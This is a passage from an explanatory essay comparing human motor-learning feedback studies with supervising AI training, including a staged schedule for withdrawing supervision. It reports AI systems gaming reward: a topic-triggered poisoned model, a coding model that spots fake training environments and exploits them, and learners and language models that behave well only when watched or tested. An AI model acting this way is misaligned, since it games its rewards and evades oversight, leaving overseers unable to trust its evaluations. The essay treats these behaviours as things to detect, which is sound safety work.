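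The trigger can be an ordinary topic. One model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. These experiments are small and artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

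Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test or a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell when a training environment is fake, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. He gives no figure for how often this happens. Cursor tries to make its training environments as much like users' computers as possible.

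A test of the learner without supervision should include cases that resemble the original fault, cases unlike any in the corrections, and some real work where mistakes would do little harm.

### A schedule for stepping back

The right pace depends on the cost of a failure, but this order suits many tasks:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Run the unaided test while full supervision is still in place for training, and decide what score the learner must reach before the next step.
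2. **Repeat the test at regular checkpoints.** Keep some cases back for the final decision, because a team that keeps adjusting the training to improve one set of scores will end up fitting the learner to those cases.
3. **Withdraw help from recoverable mistakes first.** Let the robot fumble with a plug before letting it carry glass. Automatic blocks on irreversible actions should stay, since no practical test can show that a very rare disaster won't happen.
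4. **Supervise a shrinking share of attempts.** A team might go from all of them to half, then a fifth, then a twentieth. Software should choose them at random, so that the supervisor can't drift towards the easy ones.
5. **Keep some random checks permanently.** If a new fault affects 2% of attempts and a reviewer sees 50 attempts a day, there is a 64% chance of catching it on the first day and 87% within two.
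6. **Test again after any further training.** An earlier pass applies only to the version that took the test.

Some signs call for more supervision:

- Unaided success falls below the required score, and a retest on new cases confirms it.
- The learner does well on familiar cases but increasingly badly on unfamiliar ones.
- Its behaviour differs between attempts that people watch and those they review only afterwards.
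- It starts to avoid places, tools or tasks where people used to interrupt it.
- The work changes, for example through a new camera, a new tool or a different group of users.

A serious event, such as an injury, should bring back full supervision at once.

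## How the comparison with human teaching holds up

A teacher watching a student practise makes many of the same decisions as a person supervising an AI system's training, such as how often to comment, how soon, and when to take over. Psychologists have tested these choices in experiments, and some of their results resemble those from AI training, but the causes often differ. If a result depends on something that only people do, such as forgetting or worrying about their image, someone supervising an AI system can't rely on it.

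### How much feedback a student needs

In 1984, the movement researchers Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on "knowledge of results", which means telling people how well an attempt went. Their guidance hypothesis is that frequent feedback helps people make the right movement during practice but can make them dependent on the feedback, so they do worse when it stops.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, suggest several ways feedback could hinder students who are learning a movement. Students may come to treat the feedback as part of the task. They may stop paying attention to how the movement feels, and so never learn to notice their own errors. Or they may change something after every comment and never settle on a stable movement.

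The best-known test is by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), as described by Schmidt and Bjork. One group received feedback after every practice attempt. The other received it after half of its attempts overall, starting with every attempt and tapering off. The two groups performed about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better on tests ten minutes and two days later, and its lead was larger after two days. In one of the experiments, this group still did better when everyone received feedback throughout the test, so losing feedback at the test doesn't fully explain why the other group did worse.

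*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) points out a flaw in older experiments. In two of them, every student received feedback ten times. Students who received it on every attempt made 10 attempts, while those who received it on a tenth of their attempts made 100. The second group did better on a later day, but it had practised ten times as much. The comparison is useful to a teacher who has time for only ten comments, but it doesn't show that frequent comments do harm.

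Schmidt and Shapiro separated the effect of feedback from that of the number of attempts. They had 48 students try to push a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts with feedback on each, another made 102 with feedback on every third, and the last made 34 with feedback on each. Ten minutes after practice, the students who had made only 34 attempts were less consistent than the others, so the extra attempts seem to have helped even without feedback. After two days, the groups did not differ significantly. The summary of the same document nevertheless says that less frequent feedback leads to better retention, which this experiment does not establish.

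A second experiment had a clearer result. Seventy-two students practised a similar movement 140 times, with a target of 1,000 milliseconds. Depending on their group, they saw their times on a graph after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average distance from the target was 22 milliseconds for students who saw each result at once and 52 milliseconds for those who waited for 15.

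Two days later, without feedback, the order was reversed. Students who had seen each result immediately were off target by about 51 milliseconds, and those who had seen their results in groups of 15 were off by about 26. (One sentence in the document swaps these two figures, but the rest of its account makes the direction clear.) The groups did not differ significantly in consistency. Apparently, the students with immediate results had drifted away from the target without noticing, while the others had learned to judge their own timing.

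A learner's policy doesn't usually drift in this way, because it stays the same once training stops. It also can't normally depend on feedback while it acts, because a press of "good" changes the policy's settings but isn't an input used to choose the next action. A hint that a language model reads during its task is an exception, which is why Cursor's method trains the model to act well without the hint.

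Learners can still come to depend on takeovers, as a robot does if its supervisor always lines up the plug for it. These learners need more practice at the difficult part, and giving them fewer ratings would not provide that practice.

### Small studies, uncertain effects

Later analyses cast doubt on the guidance hypothesis even for people. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of giving feedback less often, either during practice or on later tests. The results varied widely between studies, and none of the factors it examined explained why.

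A preregistered analysis of the same literature, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found 74 eligible articles but had usable data for only 37 studies, with 1,145 participants. Students with less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and by 0.21 on delayed ones, which would put a typical student with less feedback ahead of about 58% of those with full feedback on the delayed tests. The guidance hypothesis predicts this larger advantage on delayed tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

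These 37 studies averaged about 31 participants each. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, an experiment would need roughly 360 people in each of two groups. With 15 or 16 per group, the chance is less than one in ten, and experiments that did detect the effect would usually exaggerate it. The analyses leave little support for the idea that frequent feedback does serious damage, though they don't show that it is harmless.

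Individual studies also conflict. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several in which full feedback did not harm learning, including one of Winstein and Schmidt's own experiments. In *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, a thesis on timing a response to a moving stimulus, Chen found that feedback on 30% of attempts led to better retention than feedback on 70%, with no loss during practice. But in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) reached the opposite conclusion after studying slalom-like movements on a ski simulator.

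One possible explanation is that people soon find the right movement in a simple task but need guidance for longer in a complicated one. This would match the experience of robot trainers, who step in often at first and less as the robot improves. The explanation remains a guess, because McKay and colleagues found no explanatory factor.

In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*, Reid and Swafford (2020) tested whether the effect requires human reasoning. They taught 26 rats to press a left lever and then a right one. Correct sequences earned food half the time. Some rats also received lights and tones that showed whether they had been right, either on every trial or on 67% of trials. When these signals stopped, the 67% group was more accurate than both the rats that had received them on every trial and the rats that had never received them.

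The guidance hypothesis predicts that students do worse at first and better later. This result seems to fit only the second part of that prediction, because the 67% group also learned faster than the 100% group in training. Each group had only eight or nine rats, so the result needs repeating.

Saving the supervisor's labour is a better reason to give less feedback than preventing the learner from depending on it. If half as many comments produce roughly the same skill, the supervisor can spend the time saved on moments that need more attention.

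### Commenting only on large errors

A teacher can also comment only when an error is large enough. David Sherwood tested this in 1988 by telling people their movement time only when it fell outside a band around the target. Those with the widest band, 10% of the target time, were the most consistent afterwards.

A wider band also means less feedback, so the benefit might come from the lower frequency alone. Lee and Carnahan tested this in *Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* and concluded, as their subtitle puts it, that the effect is "more than just a relative frequency effect". One difference from simply giving less feedback is that a student who knows the rule can take silence to mean that the attempt was good enough.

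The band also stops people from correcting chance variation, the mistake that Deming's funnel illustrates. Suppose a student aims exactly at 1,000 milliseconds, but the attempts scatter with a standard deviation of 25. Feedback after every attempt would report an error nearly every time, even though the student's aim is correct. With a band of 50 milliseconds either side, only about 5% of attempts would lead to a comment. If the student's aim shifted by 75 milliseconds, about 84% of attempts would fall outside the band and lead to a comment.

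This reasoning also applies to a learner, since it depends only on how chance variation behaves, but it doesn't determine how wide the band should be. A later experiment on timed key presses, *Thin bandwidth knowledge of results (KR) improves performance consistency on motor skill*, supports a narrow one. A band that is too wide leaves real errors uncorrected, as a strict threshold does in a training run.

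### When immediate feedback is too early

Instant feedback may deprive a student of the chance to judge an attempt first. Schmidt and Shapiro describe an experiment in which 78 students made 90 attempts at a movement that should take 1,000 milliseconds. One group saw the result on a timer as soon as the movement ended. The other two groups waited eight seconds, and one of them had to guess its error in the meantime.

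All three groups were about equally accurate by the end of practice, and those with instant results got there soonest. Six minutes later, there was still no significant difference. After two days without feedback, their consistency differed considerably:

| Feedback during practice | Variability two days later |
|---|---|
| Instant | 167 ms |
| After eight seconds | 142 ms |
| After eight seconds, with a guess first | 103 ms |

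Swinnen, Schmidt and colleagues also concluded, in a 1990 article, that people learn a movement less well when they are told the result instantly. The proposed reason is that students who wait for the result compare it with how the movement felt, and so learn to detect their own errors.

The delay alone accounts for 25 of the 64 milliseconds between the best and worst groups, and the other 39 are associated with guessing. But the benefit of guessing has been hard to reproduce. Schmidt and Shapiro report two other experiments, each with 64 students. In the first, guessing reduced the average error after two days, but in the second it had no clear overall benefit.

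These results seem to contradict Skinner, who thought that a delay of one second ruined much of a reward's effect on a dog. The difference may be that a student knows which attempt the number refers to, even after eight seconds, whereas the dog has to connect the food with something it did earlier.

Most AI learners are in the same position as the dog. In eight seconds, a TAMER agent learning Mountain Car would choose more than 50 further actions. The learner also has no routine for examining its last action while it waits. A designer could add one by having the learner predict its score before seeing the real one, but the benefit would come from the prediction, not the delay. A supervisor should therefore keep delays short, even if longer ones suit human students.

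### Why easy practice misleads teachers

The most directly useful finding for supervisors is that people can perform well in practice but learn poorly. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment in which people memorised names and had to recall each one three times. When the three tests came one after another, people got 95% right during study but only 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items separated the tests, they got only 43% right during study but 41% later. Gradually lengthening the gaps worked best, with 48% correct on the final test.

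Varied practice can have a similar effect. In another experiment, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target. One group practised at three feet, and the other at two feet and four feet. On a final test at three feet, the second group was more accurate, though it had never practised at that distance.

Students misjudge their own practice too. Schmidt and Bjork cite a study of keyboard training in which people learned least from the schedules they liked best. Instructors may never see how their students perform months later, and some employers judge instructors by results during training. In *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease*, Bjork looks back on the 1992 article and repeats the warning that the procedures that improve performance in training may not be the best ones. Soderstrom and Bjork's review, *Learning Versus Performance*, covers the same distinction across physical and verbal skills.

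A robot's success under supervision can likewise overstate its unaided skill. Both students and AI learners should therefore be tested later, without help, and on cases they have not practised.

The reasons differ, though. Spacing helps people partly because they have to retrieve something they have begun to forget. An AI system's stored experiences don't fade between training sessions, and many algorithms already mix old and new ones at random. Variety helps an AI system because it fills gaps in the data.

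Taking over resembles physical guidance in human teaching, where a teacher or a device directs the student's movement. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared such guidance with feedback on results, giving each at two frequencies. They interpret their findings as supporting the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that heavy guidance can harm learning. People who train robots also prefer short corrections to long ones, but mainly because long ones distort the value estimates.

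### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback can also immediately worsen people's performance. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effects from experiments that compared performance with and without feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but it reduced performance in more than a third of cases. Neither chance alone nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain these reductions.

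In their explanation, feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task and the details of how to do it. It helps less, and can do harm, when it makes them think about themselves, such as whether they are talented or what the teacher thinks of them. A comment such as "your grip slipped" is therefore safer than "you're a natural".

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a later analysis of 435 education studies, found an average effect size of 0.48, again with large differences between studies. Feedback that contained more information worked better than simple reward or punishment. The same should be true of machines if Turing's argument about the limits of reward is right.

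Feedback can lower an algorithm's performance too, as unreliable approval did in some of Griffith and colleagues' tests. But nothing in those algorithms corresponds to a student losing confidence. The learner did worse because mistaken signals changed its estimates, so a kinder tone would not help, but better labels or a more cautious algorithm would.

### Giving help only when it is needed

Good tutors adjust their help to the student's last attempt. Wood and Middleton observed this in 1975, when they watched mothers teach young children to build a wooden pyramid. They ranked the mothers' help from general encouragement to a full demonstration, and described a simple rule for using it:

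- **After a failure:** give more specific help.
- **After a success:** give less.

This became known as contingent tutoring. Children whose mothers followed the rule more closely tended to do better on their own, but those mothers may have differed in other ways. Wood, Wood and Middleton therefore ran an experiment in 1978 in which one tutor used four styles, and the children who received contingent help did best. Between the two studies, Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the word "scaffolding" for help that lets a child complete a task that would otherwise be too hard.

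The rule also determines how often the student will succeed. Help increases after every failure and decreases after every success, so its level is stable only when the two are equally common. The student will therefore succeed about half the time. If the tutor waits for two successes in a row before reducing help, the balance comes where the probability of two successes is one half:

**p² = 0.5, so p = 0.71**

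A child building a pyramid or a robot handling a plug can fail half the time without harm. When failures are more serious, the supervisor can require a longer run of successes before stepping back. Requiring ten in a row would put the balance at a success rate of about 93%. UniIntervene++ uses a related rule to decide how long a robot works unassisted.

Driving lessons show what can happen when help ends abruptly. An instructor with a second set of pedals can prevent a crash the student would have caused, so a clean record in lessons is weak evidence of how the student will drive alone. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak reported in 2003 that new drivers' collision rates fell most steeply during their first six months on the road, so they evidently learned much of what they needed after lessons ended. Lessons also tend to avoid the hardest conditions, such as driving at night with friends in the car,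 which is another reason to test a robot on the full range of its task before its supervisor leaves.

Teachers can also let students ask for feedback when they want it. According to *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, 2022), the benefit of letting people control part of their practice is small and can't currently be distinguished from zero. Systems that signal when they need help, such as ThriftyDAgger, are still useful because they save the supervisor from watching every step, even if choosing when to get help does nothing for the robot's learning.

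### How people respond to being watched

Monitoring can affect people before anyone corrects them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld paired participants in a game about effort. One decided how much money to give up, and the other received twice that amount. The receiver could insist on a small minimum or leave the choice open. When the minimum was low, givers gave less on average than they did with no minimum. Many seem to have taken the minimum as a sign of distrust.

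The effect is less dependable than it first appeared. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment with several other groups of students and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were mostly small and usually not large enough to make control counterproductive.

Monitoring can also keep people honest. In a study published in 2002, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues worked with a company whose telephone fundraisers earned more if they claimed more successful calls. The company secretly varied how many false claims it appeared to catch. Some employees cheated more when the checks seemed to weaken, but many did not.

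The employees who cheated more are like the learners in Langlois and Everitt's tests that behaved well only where the supervisor checked. Some language models also act differently when they appear to recognise a test. For both employees and AI systems, unpredictable checks are more informative than checks at known times.

People sometimes put in less effort when they are controlled, but this effect has no obvious counterpart in a robot's training. Blocking an action changes the data and the reward, and the policy responds only to those. Language models may be an exception, because they learn from human-written text, which contains many examples of people resenting control.

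### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A student can ask why a teacher objected, and can often work out the intention without asking. People rely on that understanding when they use reward to communicate. A learner trained on button presses receives only numbers, so it can score well in ways the supervisor never intended. Language models are closer to human students in this respect because they can also learn from explanations, as Anthropic's models did.

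Unlike a teacher, the supervisor of an AI system can copy the learner. The feedback experiments needed hundreds of people per group partly because students differ so much. Copies of an AI system start out identical, so a supervisor can correct one and compare it with the others. Flight instructors who judged whether shouting worked by a cadet's next manoeuvre couldn't see how the same cadet would have flown without it.

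In the table, "evidence" means experiments or recorded cases support both sides of the comparison. "Argument" means the conclusion about learners follows from how their training works. "Mixed" means experiments support the claim about people, but the claim about learners is supported mainly by argument.

| Point of comparison | Students | Learners | Does it hold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with help can overstate skill | Easy practice can lead to poor results later | Policies that do well with help can fail alone | Yes | Evidence |
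| Frequent feedback creates dependence | Possibly, but the average effect is small and uncertain | Feedback isn't usually an input to the policy | Mostly not | Mixed |
| Small errors are best left alone | Often, though the best band is unclear | Correcting chance variation adds more variation | Yes | Mixed |
| A delay of a few seconds helps | It may help students judge their own errors | It makes credit assignment harder | No | Evidence |
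| Feedback can lower performance | Attention may shift from the task to the self | Wrong signals distort estimates | In result, but not in cause | Evidence for the result, argument for the cause |
| Help should shrink after success | Contingent tutoring improved children's unaided work | Longer unassisted periods reduced human work | Yes, though the measures differ | Evidence |
| Behaviour depends on being watched | Some people cheat more when checks weaken | Some learners behave well only where checks occur | Partly | Evidence |
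| Control causes resentment | Sometimes, but repetitions found small effects | A robot's policy responds only to data and reward | Mostly not | Mixed |
| The pupil can infer the teacher's intent | Yes, and can also ask | Not from numbers alone, though language models can use explanations | Only in part | Mixed |
| The teacher can undo, copy and retest | No | Yes, if someone has saved the earlier version | No | Argument |
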